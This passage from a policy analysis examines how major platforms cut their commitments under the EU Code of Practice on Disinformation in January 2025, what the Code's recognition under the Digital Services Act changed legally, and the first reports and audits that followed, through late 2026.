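Microsoft made the deepest cuts, with all three of its services dropping more than half of the commitments they had accepted. LinkedIn and Bing dropped the entire fact-checking chapter. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* reports that LinkedIn called the measures "not proportionate" to its risk profile, citing its annual risk assessments.

LinkedIn's own assessment from August 2024 does not support this very well. Democracy Reporting International found that LinkedIn had rated election misinformation and other electoral risks as "likely" and their severity as "critical", which made the overall risk "high". LinkedIn had also listed its work with outside fact-checkers among the measures that reduced the risk. It wrote that the Code's measures were not a necessary addition to its existing ones, but those existing measures included fact-checking.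 LinkedIn was in effect relying on fact-checkers to show that it had the risk under control while declining to commit to working with them in future.

LinkedIn could have argued more convincingly that people use it mainly for work and that it has far fewer users than Facebook. Those differences could justify a smaller fact-checking programme, but they are a weaker reason for having no commitment at all, because the Code sets no minimum number of fact-checks.

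LinkedIn also dropped commitments on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges". It considered terms such as "critical thinking" and "safe design practices" too vague. Democracy Reporting International replied that the Code is easier to audit than the DSA itself because it lists specific things to report under each commitment, such as how many people saw a media literacy tool.

The group is right about the reporting, but an auditor also has to decide whether a company has kept its promise, and a view count does not show whether LinkedIn has done enough to "strengthen" media literacy. The comparison with the DSA also overlooks LinkedIn's incentive, because the company can avoid an audit of a voluntary commitment by dropping it but must undergo an audit of its DSA duties however vague they are.

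LinkedIn gave a narrower reason for leaving Commitment 20, on tools that show where a picture or video came from. It said the Code would require it to "develop" such technology, but it preferred to use other companies' standards, such as C2PA, a system for attaching a record of origin to a file. Democracy Reporting International rejects this reading because the Code names C2PA as a suitable example. In May 2024 an employee of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had told other members of the Code's working group on generative AI that such tools were an important part of Microsoft's work, according to emails published by the US House Judiciary Committee.

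Bing withdrew from nearly all the measures on manipulation, including those on malicious deepfakes. Microsoft Advertising dropped its promises to provide enough money and staff to carry out the Code and to report its progress every year. It kept only three of the 13 monitoring measures, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether it meets its other commitments.

### Meta and TikTok

Meta kept almost all its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram, two weeks after announcing that it would end fact-checking in the United States. It dropped the two measures on a shared repository of fact-checks, which the signatories had never built. It also withdrew from Commitment 21, which included a promise to compare the audiences of false posts and corrections.

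Meta said the chapter still described its current practices in the EU, but it made no promise about how long the programme would last. It said it would keep the chapter "under review" in light of its 7 January announcement and changes such as the introduction of Community Notes.

Meta's caveat did not criticise the European programme's results, which the company had praised six months earlier. In a July 2024 letter to the Commission, also among the House Judiciary Committee's exhibits, Meta called its 29 EU fact-checking partners the largest network of any provider. It cited an estimate by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita that more than 88% of election misinformation on Facebook had received visible action. This is far higher than TrustLab's figure from the same election period, presumably because Maldita examined posts that fact-checkers had already identified as false.

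TikTok kept eight of its 11 fact-checking measures, including those on paying fact-checkers and giving them information. It dropped the measure on integrating their work into its service. It also dropped Commitments 21 and 22, which would have given users fact-checks and signs of how trustworthy a source is. TikTok made its remaining fact-checking promises conditional on "other signatories providing similar services" doing the same.

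A company might reasonably object to paying for work that its competitors avoid, a problem the Commission had noted with the 2018 Code. But TikTok did not say which competitors would have to stay, or how many. YouTube also hosts short videos and had just left the chapter, so TikTok could arguably have claimed immediately that its condition had not been met. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to leave if Meta did. Much of what remained of the fact-checking chapter therefore depended on Meta, which had publicly reserved the right to leave.

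### Political advertising

Google and TikTok withdrew from every measure on political advertising. Google said it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the new regulation on them took effect in October 2025. It had announced this in November 2024, arguing that the regulation's definitions were so broad that it could not reliably identify political ads at scale. TikTok said the measures did not apply because it did not allow political ads.

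A company that carries no political ads has no need to label or archive them, so this reason is valid for most of the chapter, but not for Commitment 5. There, signatories promise to state clearly how far they permit or prohibit political advertising, which applies just as much to a ban. A platform must also be able to recognise political ads to keep them out. During the Romanian elections, Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had got around TikTok's ban. TikTok said it would "endeavour" to keep publishing enforcement figures, which is more than Google offered in its document.

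Google's new document replaced the 2022 version in full before the company had left the political advertising market. Google could therefore sell political ads before the German election of February 2025 without being subject to any of the Code's commitments on them, although the DSA's general rules on advertising still applied.

Meta continued to sell political ads and kept 21 of Facebook's 24 measures.

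### Researchers' access to data

All the platforms withdrew from Commitment 27. They had promised to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers and their proposals, so that approved researchers could study non-public data. In May 2023, EDMO had set up a working group to create such a body.

Google wrote that the commitment conflicted with Article 40 of the DSA and that the Commission would settle the matter in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules issued under the law. This is the strongest case of a company dropping a commitment because a law dealt with the same subject. Article 40 has national regulators approve researchers, so a second body with the same power could have caused confusion.

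Platforms gave up the voluntary arrangement before the Commission had adopted the delegated act needed for its replacement. Google could have kept the commitment, with the independent body advising regulators instead of competing with them. Article 40 does not require platforms to fund such a body, and the Code's amended preamble already provided that the law would prevail wherever the two overlapped.

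The companies differed more on other kinds of support for research. Google kept all four measures under Commitment 28, on helping researchers who study its services in good faith. LinkedIn cut its research measures from 11 to three. Those it dropped included a promise to make funds available for research on disinformation, a decision that Article 40 does not explain.

### Why the companies cut back when they did

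EFCSN's *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) called it "incongruous" that platforms had accepted the measures while they were voluntary and abandoned them as they gained legal strength. The timing makes more sense if platforms left because of that legal strength, since the coming audits made it riskier to fail to meet a commitment.

LinkedIn's reference to "auditing challenges" is direct evidence for this explanation. Google worried about what three advertising measures "could require" and insisted on approximate reporting, which also suggests that its lawyers had read the text with an auditor in mind. TikTok is perhaps the most telling case. It had accepted 24 political advertising measures in 2022 although it already banned political ads, and seems to have seen no need to remove them until an audit was approaching.

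The audits do not explain all the cuts, since Microsoft Advertising made the largest percentage cut although the Commission had not designated it as a very large platform. A simpler reason may be that the Code took up a lot of staff time. A Microsoft employee complained to the Commission in July 2023 of the "tremendous workload" created by its meetings, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). WhatsApp and Messenger, which were both largely outside the DSA, made the smallest cuts. This is weak evidence for the audit explanation, because most of what they had accepted concerned running the Code and they had little else to drop.

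American politics is another possible explanation. AllSides' *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube* (2025) described Google's decision alongside efforts by the heads of US technology companies, including Google's chief executive, to court Trump. Mark Zuckerberg and Apple's Tim Cook had directly urged Trump to oppose EU enforcement. Meta referred to its American announcement in its subscription document, so politics very probably influenced its caveat.

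The change in Washington may also have made it easier to refuse the Commission. In June 2023, Google employees wrote in an internal email that companies did not "really have a choice" about joining the EU's voluntary initiatives. The Republican staff who published the email regard the Code as censorship and chose their quotations to support that view. But if the email reflects what Google believed in 2023, the company seems to have felt freer to refuse by January 2025, when it rejected a whole chapter of the Code in writing.

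The political explanation works less well for the cuts as a whole. The companies had known since May 2024, almost six months before the US election, that the conversion was coming. Walker wrote that Google had told the Commission its position before his letter, though Axios does not report when. Many of the dropped measures, such as Microsoft Advertising's promise to report every year, had no obvious political significance. In the same month, as Agence Europe noted, the platforms accepted the conversion of the hate speech code, which Trump's allies also disliked. Politics may have influenced how openly Google and Meta announced their positions more than how many measures the companies dropped.

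A third possibility is that platforms dropped commitments they had never really carried out. EFCSN described their record on the 2022 commitments as "shaky at best". The shared repository did not exist, and YouTube had done little or nothing with fact-checks. Mündges and Park had given the platforms' reports their lowest scores for support to researchers and fact-checkers, and platforms then dropped more than half the measures in both of those chapters. Botan and Meyer had rated the compliance of Microsoft, which cut the most, as low on all eight commitments they examined.

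Companies also dropped some commitments in areas where they had scored relatively well. Botan and Meyer gave Google their only high ratings for fact-checking, yet Google left that chapter completely. Reports on political advertising received the best scores of any chapter in Mündges and Park's review, but the companies dropped more than half of that chapter's measures.

The first and third explanations fit together well. A company faces little risk from an unkept promise until an auditor checks it. This would explain most of Microsoft's cuts, YouTube's exit from fact-checking and Meta's decision to keep a chapter that matched what it was already doing. It does not explain Google Search, which could have cited the fact-checks it already displayed. Google may have wanted a single position for both services, or objected in principle to a regulator having any say in how it ranks information.

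Early drafts of the subscription documents would be the best evidence of why the platforms dropped these commitments. If Google or Microsoft had already removed the fact-checking measures in a draft from the summer of 2024, Trump's victory could not have been the main cause. If the measures disappeared only after November, the political explanation would be much stronger. Internal legal advice on the audits would also help, and American investigators have shown they can obtain company documents about the Code.

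Researchers could also compare each dropped measure with the company's earlier record on it. If companies dropped measures to keep audits from exposing unkept promises, they would have dropped the ones on which they had performed worst and kept the others. The existing reviews cover too few commitments, and rate them too broadly, to test this properly.

What companies did after January 2025 may also help show why they dropped the commitments. A company that objected to fact-checking itself, or wanted to please Washington, would be more likely to stop working with fact-checkers than one that mainly feared audits, which could continue the work without promising to. But a company may also stop an activity to save money once it no longer has to report on it.

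## What recognition under the Digital Services Act changed in law, February to July 2025

On 13 February 2025, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the 2022 Code as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July. The endorsement connected the Code's commitments to existing parts of the DSA, chiefly the rules on audits and on reducing systemic risk, but did not turn the commitments into law.

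### What the Act provides for codes

Under Article 45 of the final text issued by the Council of the European Union, the Commission and the Board "encourage and facilitate" voluntary codes that help to apply the Act. When a significant systemic risk affects several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to draw up a code together with other companies, regulators and campaign groups. *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2024) contrasts these codes, which private organisations write, with the guidelines on reducing risk that the Commission can issue under Article 35. The Commission writes those guidelines itself and must consult the public on them.

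The Commission and the Board must aim for codes that have specific objectives, contain indicators to measure whether signatories achieve them, and take account of everyone affected, particularly citizens. They assess each code against these aims, monitor its results and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board "may invite" them to take the necessary action, which is the strongest sanction in Article 45.

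The Digital Services Act contains no procedure for converting an existing code. The Commission and the Board used their general power to assess codes, and "conversion" is the usual name for what followed their approval. Böswald (2025), in *Soft Law, Hard Risks*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, writes that the codes on disinformation and hate speech were "squeezed" into the Act's framework, when new codes could have emerged from the Act itself.

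**Joining a code to reduce risk (Article 35(1)(h)).** Article 35 lists 11 kinds of measures, one of which is cooperating with other platforms through a code. Recital 104 adds that, for disinformation, adhering to a code and complying with it "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigating measure". The word "may" means that a platform can choose other measures and that the Commission can decide that following the code was not enough.

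Under recital 104, if a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the Commission could take the refusal into account, where relevant, when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act. This does not apply to a company that gives good reasons or was never invited. A recital cannot create a duty on its own, so the Commission would still have to prove a breach of an article, with the refusal as one piece of evidence.

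The annual audit of a very large platform covers its duties under the Act and, through Article 37(1)(b), "any commitments undertaken" under a recognised code. Auditors therefore do not examine commitments the platform has declined.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the measures, or why it will not and what it has done about the problem instead. It must publish this report along with the audit.

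The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so the Act adds safeguards. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The firm also cannot sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

### How auditors are to judge a commitment

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed audit rules. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", an auditing term for high but not absolute confidence. Audits should also follow one another without gaps, to provide what the European Commission calls a "continuum of supervision" over both the Act and the codes. A platform should therefore not be able to keep a few months of poor compliance out of the audited period.

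The regulation does much less to settle what counts as keeping a promise. Article 5 requires each platform to give the auditor its own benchmarks, and the Code's preamble repeats this rule. (These internal benchmarks are separate from the Code's role as a benchmark for the Commission.) Suppose two platforms have promised to act against fake accounts. One aims to close 95% of reported fake accounts within two days, while the other aims only to have a written policy and a team that applies it. An auditor who relied on these benchmarks could pass the second platform and fail the first, even if the first had closed far more accounts.

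Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network sees this as significant "wiggle room" for platforms (quoted in Jahangir, 2025, *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is Now Part of the Digital Services Act*). He also said that the Commission had given too little guidance for anyone to measure the quality of the audits. Böswald similarly said that the codes had never been independently audited before and that no standard method existed for doing so.

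### What the Commission and the Board decided

The Commission issued an opinion and the Board issued separate conclusions. According to Hermanns, both found that the Code would contribute to the proper application of the Act, as Article 45(1) requires, and that it met the aims in Article 45(3) on objectives, indicators, reporting and the interests of those affected.

The Code easily meets most of Article 45's conditions. It has stated aims and regular reports, and fact-checkers and campaign groups helped to write it. It less clearly meets the condition on indicators. Article 45 refers to indicators that measure whether a code achieves its objectives, but most of the Code's figures count what companies do. The structural indicators were meant to fill this gap but were still incomplete. The Commission and the Board could approve the Code anyway because Article 45 requires them only to "aim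 to ensure" that a code contains such indicators. They approved the Code based on its design and did not need evidence that it had reduced disinformation.

Besides better data and a wider Rapid Response System, the Commission and the Board wanted the Task-force to swiftly discuss platforms' commitments in the Code's main areas, with "concrete follow-up". The full press release, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, presents these points as recommendations that platforms are encouraged to consider, so they are not conditions of approval.

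Stanislav Matejka, vice-chair of a European association of media regulators, told Jahangir in an interview that the Board had also concluded that auditors should have real expertise in disinformation. The signatories had removed a similar requirement from the Code four months earlier, along with the rest of Commitment 44.

#### Platforms that had accepted only part of the Code

The Commission and the Board endorsed the Code even though they knew from the new subscription documents how much of the Code the largest platforms had just dropped. The request for a Task-force discussion was probably a polite response to these cuts.

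The Commission said in its announcement that "full adherence" to the Code may count as an appropriate measure against risk, but it made no similar statement about partial adherence and did not define "full". The word cannot mean all 43 commitments, because one of them applies only to fact-checking organisations. A more workable test, in the preamble published by the Commission, is whether a platform has signed up to everything "relevant and pertinent" to its services.

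Each company decides which commitments are relevant to it when it subscribes, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to accept that judgment when it enforces Article 35. Google, for example, declared the fact-checking chapter unsuitable for Search, which already displayed fact-checks. The Commission could reasonably conclude that the chapter was relevant and that Google's adherence was incomplete. It is doubtful that any large platform fully adhered to the Code when it took effect, since even Facebook and Instagram had withdrawn from some commitments that applied to them.

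### What changed on 1 July 2025

The Commission chose this date so that audits of the Code would coincide with the platforms' existing DSA audits. The table sets out the position before and after.

| | Until 30 June 2025 | From 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 2022 Code: 44 commitments, 128 measures | Code of Conduct: 43 commitments, 128 measures |
| **Legal standing** | An agreement between signatories, outside the DSA's system of codes | The same agreement, recognised under Article 45 |
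| **Joining and leaving** | Voluntary | Still voluntary, but the Commission may take into account an unexplained refusal of its invitation to take part |
| **Choice of commitments** | Each signatory decides | Each signatory still decides |
| **Checks on very large platforms** | Platforms' own reports, and reviews by outsiders | The same, plus a yearly independent audit of accepted commitments |
| **Checks on other signatories** | Yearly reports | Yearly reports, with no DSA audit |
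| **Value of keeping commitments** | No recognised status under the DSA | May count as an appropriate measure under Article 35, but does not prove compliance |
| **Result of breaking commitments** | Criticism from the Commission and others | A possible negative audit opinion, which the platform must publish and answer, and possible use as evidence |
| **Fine for breaking a commitment as such** | None | None |
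| **Duties under Articles 34 and 35** | Binding | Binding, and unchanged |

The clearest change is the audit, which applies automatically and gives the Commission an outside opinion on commitments that platforms previously assessed themselves. The Code's value as a risk mitigation measure is less certain because it depends on how the Commission uses its discretion in each case.

### A benchmark is weaker than a presumption

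EU product law often uses a presumption of conformity. If a toy maker follows an official European safety standard, authorities presume that the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the toy is unsafe or the standard is inadequate, so following the standard gives the manufacturer considerable legal certainty.

The DSA does not give signatories of a code this advantage. Under recital 104, taking part in a code and implementing it "should not in itself presume compliance". Recital 102 takes the same approach to technical standards. A platform can cite the Code as evidence that its measures are adequate, but the Commission can weigh that against other evidence, such as a fake-account network that the Code's measures failed to stop.

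The lack of a presumption of compliance may sometimes make little difference in practice. The Commission has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine, and it would find it awkward to condemn a platform for following a text that it had endorsed as a strong set of measures. Griffin considers participation perhaps the most straightforward way for a platform to demonstrate compliance. The lack of a presumption matters more when a platform has formally met every commitment but the results are still poor.

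A presumption would also have been hard to justify. The platforms helped write the Code, and they choose their own commitments and supply the benchmarks for their own audits. If meeting those commitments had created a presumption, a platform could have signed up to a few easy ones and shifted the burden of proof to the Commission.

It is less clear whether the Code is also a benchmark for companies that have not signed. The February 2025 press release described it as a benchmark for "determining platforms' compliance with the DSA", which could include any very large platform. A later European Commission notice, on the first reports after recognition, called it a benchmark for platforms that "adhere to and comply with" its commitments. Under this narrower wording, the Code would mainly help signatories show that they comply. But Article 35 does not stop the Commission from comparing a non-signatory's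 measures with those its competitors have agreed to.

### Can the Commission fine a platform for breaking the Code?

Recognition made non-compliance with the Code "sanctionable", as Mündges and Park expected, but only indirectly. Article 74 allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for three things: breaking the Act, disobeying an interim order, and breaking a commitment that the Commission has made binding under Article 71. Article 71 covers commitments a company makes to settle an investigation, as TikTok did over its ad archive, but not commitments under the Code.

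A broken promise could still contribute to a fine in several ways:

- **As evidence of a breach of Article 35.** If a platform relies on fact-checkers to reduce election risks and an auditor finds that it has hardly used them, the Commission can argue that the platform's measures were not effective.
- **Through the duties surrounding the audit.** The promise is voluntary, but the audit of it is compulsory. A platform that withholds data from the auditor, or does not respond to a negative opinion within a month, breaks Article 37.
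- **Through a settlement.** During an investigation, a platform could offer to carry out a measure from the Code. Once the Commission made the offer binding, the platform could face a fine for breaking it, as well as penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission can also formally demand information during an investigation and fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for an incorrect or misleading answer. This penalty does not apply to a misleading figure in an ordinary report under the Code.

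The first of these routes is the most important but probably also the hardest to use. The Commission would have to prove that a platform's measures as a whole fell short, and a broken commitment would rarely be enough. Many broken commitments would be weak evidence of systemic risk. If a platform updates the Transparency Centre after 60 days instead of the promised 30, it has broken Measure 36.1, but voters are no more exposed to disinformation than before. Even a platform that breaks a more substantial commitment may have reduced the risk by other means.

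### One election risk, three platforms

Three hypothetical video platforms each have 60 million monthly users in the EU and a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. Two weeks before a national election, a network of fake accounts on all three starts spreading a video that gives the wrong polling date.

Articles 34 and 35 bind all three platforms equally, and the maximum fine for breaking them is €600 million in each case.

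#### The full signatory

This platform has accepted every commitment relevant to its service. If a fact-checker reports the network through the Rapid Response System, and the platform closes the accounts and labels the video that evening, it can show the Commission a positive audit and argue that it used measures the Commission has endorsed. This would be a strong defence even if 100,000 people had already seen the video, because Article 35 does not require platforms to eliminate a risk.

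If the platform has no fact-checking partner in that country and nobody reads the alert, the auditor should give a negative opinion on the commitments concerned. The platform must respond to the opinion within a month, and the Commission can use it in a case under Article 35. Signing would then leave the platform worse off in one respect, because an auditor would have documented its failure to keep a specific commitment.

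#### The partial signatory

A second platform has accepted the commitments on fake accounts but declined the chapter on fact-checking. In its subscription document, it says that user-written notes serve the same purpose.

The part of the yearly audit required by Article 37(1)(b) covers only the platform's commitments on fake accounts. However, the audit also covers Article 35, so the auditor still has to consider whether the platform's measures, including the notes, are reasonable and effective. This is harder to judge without an agreed list of figures for the platform to report.

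The platform cannot easily claim "full adherence", but it may still comply with the Act. If a clear note appears on the video within an hour, the platform may have protected voters better than a full signatory whose fact-checkers took three days. But if the note appears after the election, the Commission can ask why the platform rejected a measure its competitors use.

Recital 104 concerns a refusal to take part in a code. It does not mention platforms that take part but decline a whole chapter, so this platform's position is unclear. The Commission could argue that declining a whole chapter without good reason is a partial refusal.

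#### The non-signatory

The third platform, like X, has declined to join the code. In *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part of European Digital Services Act* (2025), Agence Europe called X a "notable exception" among the major platforms. The third platform's auditor examines only its compliance with the Act, including Article 35.

Some commentators describe a slightly stricter test for platforms that have not signed the Code than the Act does. Böswald writes that non-signatories must prove they meet equivalent standards, and Democracy Reporting International writes that their measures must be "equally or more effective". Neither test appears in Articles 34 or 35. A measure could be somewhat less effective than the Code's and still be reasonable, proportionate and effective enough. The Commission would have to establish a breach, and showing that the platform had not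 signed would not be enough.

The commentators may well be right about what will happen in practice, though. The Code is the most detailed description available of what platforms can do about disinformation, so the Commission is likely to compare a non-signatory's measures with it. A platform that can show it closed fake accounts quickly should have little trouble with that comparison, but it would struggle to show this without records.

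If the Commission did find a breach, the platform would have to submit an action plan. Under Article 75, the plan may include a promise to join a code, and the Commission must consider that promise when deciding whether the plan is sufficient. No other part of the Act puts as much pressure on a particular company to join the Code.

### The objection that the Code compels censorship

American critics, including the Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, consider the word "voluntary" misleading. They can point to the 2023 email in which Google employees doubted that companies had a choice.

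The argument is roughly that Article 35 is too vague for a platform to be sure it complies, and that the Commission decides whether it does and can fine it billions of euros if it does not. A prudent company will therefore take the safest course and join a code that the Commission has endorsed. On this argument, because the Code concerns mostly lawful speech, the EU can use it to obtain restrictions that it could not easily impose by law.

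Griffin broadly supports the use of codes but accepts much of the argument that platforms are pressured into joining them. Under Recital 103, companies are free to decide whether to take part, but in some circumstances it is "important" that very large platforms do so. She calls this "paradoxical and arguably disingenuous", and considers participation almost unavoidable for them. Her evidence includes Vice-President Jourová's warning, after Twitter left the Code, that the Commission would scrutinise the company "vigorously and urgently". Griffin is also concerned that companies and unelected officials negotiate rules on contested political subjects outside the normal legislative process.

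One reply is that companies have refused. X left the Code in 2023 and faced no penalty. In January 2025, after Griffin wrote, Google and Microsoft dropped whole chapters, and the Commission endorsed the Code three weeks after publishing their decisions. This is strong evidence against the claim that large platforms cannot refuse. It is weaker evidence that they feel no pressure, because some may have stayed in the Code out of caution and the Commission could take a harder line in future.

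Another reply, from experts who spoke to Jahangir, is that neither the DSA nor the Code requires platforms to remove content, and that both address risks created by the platforms themselves. Much of the Code deals with fake accounts, advertising archives, data for researchers, and labels, which can add information to a false video without removing it. The preamble also requires signatories to respect freedom of expression and to act proportionately.

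This reply is mostly right but incomplete. Under Commitment 1, platforms stop advertising money from reaching sources of disinformation, and under Commitment 18 they limit the spread of harmful false content. Both can reduce the audience for lawful speech, or the money it earns, without deleting it. Whether that is censorship depends partly on how broadly one uses the word, but people who publish lawful material may reasonably object if official pressure makes a platform treat them less favourably.

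The Code may not be the main source of that pressure. Without it, Articles 34 and 35 would be just as vague, and the Commission would have even more freedom to interpret them. Griffin notes that the Commission's first major publication on good practice in reducing systemic risk concerned Russian disinformation and clearly indicated that platforms should remove more of it. Free-speech advocates criticised this as state pressure on lawful content. A published code at least lets outsiders see what platforms have agreed to, and gives a company something to cite if an official asks for more.

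The objection is strongest where it concerns the Commission's several roles. The Commission issued the Guidance for the 2022 Code, endorsed the resulting Code, chairs the Task-force and enforces the Act. Böswald also sees its dual role as facilitator and enforcer as a complication. A company that disagrees with the Commission in the Task-force knows that the same institution may later investigate it. The EU courts, which can overturn fines, cannot easily review a promise that a company made in the hope of avoiding one.

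### The objection that platforms choose their own standard

Many European critics have nearly the opposite complaint. Platforms choose their own commitments and audit criteria, so a company that promises less has fewer chances to fail.

Several of the experts Jahangir interviewed doubted that recognition would solve this. Claes de Vreese of the University of Amsterdam said that the voluntary code was not working as intended and that companies were leaving it. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation did not think the Code was enough to judge whether companies were committed to tackling disinformation. Alexandre Alaphilippe of EU DisinfoLab complained that Brussels keeps introducing frameworks, reviewing them and replacing them. He added that platforms have far more money than the groups expected to monitor them.

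Defenders of the Code can reply that services need some choice because they create different risks. Griffin counts the Code's modular structure as an advantage for this reason, because it allows detailed promises without forcing every service to make the same ones. This is a good argument for letting WhatsApp decline rules on recommendation systems, but not for letting a company decide by itself that a measure it already uses is irrelevant.

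More importantly, a platform that opts out of the Code is still bound by the Act. Mündges said that if Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes in Europe, for example, it would have to demonstrate that the notes were effective.

The strength of this reply depends on how demanding the audit of Article 35 turns out to be. When a platform drops a commitment, its auditor can no longer ask a fairly definite question, such as whether the platform has a fact-checking partner for every member state. The auditor must instead apply the vaguer wording of Article 35, and a well-prepared company can usually make a plausible case that it complies.

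The Commission could partly correct this without changing the Act. It could issue guidelines under Article 35 on disinformation in general, explain what it means by "full adherence", or publish its reasons when it considers a platform's excuse for declining a commitment inadequate. Each step would make it harder for platforms to choose their own standard, but would also give the Commission more influence over how they treat lawful speech, which the American critics fear.

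## Reports, audits and enforcement since July 2025

The first audit reports to cover the Code had only begun to appear by early December 2026, 17 months after recognition took effect. The Commission had drawn on the Code in drafting new election guidelines but did not mention the Code when announcing its two latest actions against Meta, one of the main signatories.

### The first reports after recognition

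On 24 March 2026 the signatories published their first reports since the code was recognised under the Digital Services Act, covering July to December 2025. According to the European Commission, these include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, as well as data on the platforms' measures against disinformation.

Recognition changed little about what the platforms had to report. They had already cut their commitments in January 2025, so the same subscription documents applied to the last reports before recognition and the first ones after it. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), its seventh under the 2022 text, refers to the subscription form Meta submitted in January 2025 and covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

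On advertising, the report closely resembles Meta's earlier ones. Meta again counts the ads it removed for misinformation and combines the figures for Facebook and Instagram. It also says it bans ads containing content that outside fact-checkers have rated false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire or "True". Including "True" is presumably a mistake, since it would mean banning ads with accurate content, and it appears in a report on commitments that auditors now examine.

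According to its contents page, Google's report for the same period devotes about 13 pages to the ten commitments on political advertising, all of which Google had abandoned, and 18 pages to Commitment 14 alone, which covers fake accounts and other manipulation. Length is a poor guide to how much a company has promised, however, because the reporting template can reproduce the wording of a measure the company has declined.

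TikTok's report, for example, reproduces the whole of Measure 1.5, under which platforms give independent auditors access to confirm the accuracy of their figures on advertising revenue and disinformation. Below the measure, the Transparency Centre shows TikTok's answer that it did not subscribe to it in January 2025.

LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists only Measure 1.3 under the commitment to cut off money for disinformation. That measure concerns showing advertisers where their ads appear. LinkedIn answered "No" when asked whether it had introduced anything new to carry out the commitment. It also left the fact-checking chapter, so it no longer has to publish how many posts fact-checkers reviewed.

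None of these reports can show whether people saw less disinformation. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has tried to measure the problem independently, with indicators that can be compared across platforms and over time. After two rounds of measurement, its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) concludes that the major platforms' permissiveness towards misleading content appears to be a lasting feature of how they are designed and run. X stood out because low-credibility accounts there were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility ones.

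These results fill part of the gap left by the signatories' unfinished structural indicators, but they do not isolate the effect of recognition. Science Feedback overstates the legal change when it writes that recognition created a legal basis for enforcement "for the first time". Articles 34 and 35 already applied to the largest platforms, and breaking the Code still carries no fine of its own.

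The Code has gained at least one signatory. QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors media coverage of climate change, joined in October 2026.

### When the audits take place

Audit reports appear months after the conduct they describe. Google's second audit period ran from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, and its auditor, EY, finished on 27 August. Most very large platforms published their reports in late November or early December.

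Google's audit period ended a month before the Code took effect, so its audit reports published in 2025 could not cover the Code. If Google kept the same dates for the next cycle, that audit covers the Code's first 11 months, through May 2026. Anything Google has done since then will probably not appear in an audit report until late 2027.

| Audit cycle | Publication | Services | Codes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
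| First | 2024 | 19 | None |
| Second | November and December 2025 | 23, of which 21 had published | Hate speech code, in part |
| Third | From late November 2026 | Still incomplete on 1 December | Hate speech code and disinformation Code |

In the first cycle, auditors had no recognised codes to examine. Bing's auditor gave no opinion on codes of conduct in its 2024 report because the requirement did not yet exist (Microsoft, 2024). The auditor also gave no assurance about the separate document describing Microsoft's response to the audit. A platform can therefore publish an account of how it is fixing a problem before an independent party has checked that account.

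The hate speech code is the best indication of how a first audit of a code might go. Seven very large platforms had signed it. According to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's journal *Compact*, five of them included the results in their 2025 audit reports: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube. TikTok had not yet included the code, and X did not report on individual commitments. The Commission and the Board had recognised that code only in January 2025, so some unevenness was understandable. But if platforms handle the disinformation Code in the same way, outsiders may not learn which commitments a company met.

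Of the 21 services that had published reports in the second audit cycle, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Yet only 6% of the auditors' opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. A single failure can apparently make the overall opinion negative, so a platform could fail its audit over a duty that has nothing to do with disinformation.

### What the first audits can test

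It is too early to say how Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, TikTok, Bing and LinkedIn did in their first audits under the Code. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that companies had not yet published all of that year's documents. It draws on new risk assessments from Meta, Google and TikTok, which are the companies' own accounts of their risks, while the auditors' conclusions appear in separate reports.

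After the January 2025 cuts, the scope of the audits ranged from 33 items for Bing to 96 each for Facebook and Instagram. The audits of YouTube, Google Search, LinkedIn and Bing covered no fact-checking commitments. LinkedIn could therefore receive a fully positive result on the Code without working with any fact-checkers, while Facebook could receive a negative one because its much larger programme lacked a partner in Malta. Ranking the platforms by their share of positive results tends to favour those that committed to the least.

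Compact expects auditors' work on the Code to inform their judgement of related DSA duties, including those on systemic risk and researchers' access to data. If an auditor finds that a platform ignored researchers' applications, for example, this could count against the platform under both the Code and Article 40 of the DSA. This overlap would give the Code some practical effect, but only where a platform is still signed up to the relevant commitment.

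A negative audit finding does not necessarily change a company's behaviour. Pornhub, also a very large platform, again refused in its 2026 risk assessment to introduce age verification across its site. It argued that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report.

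FTI contradicted a paying client, which is encouraging for the audits. But Pornhub did not back down, even though protecting minors is a binding duty. A platform has less to fear from a negative finding on a voluntary commitment, and it can drop the commitment by explaining that it is no longer "practicable".

The new risk assessments also give figures without the totals needed to interpret them, as the Code's reports did. TikTok wrote that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir found it unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform.

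### Fact-checking after the January 2025 cuts

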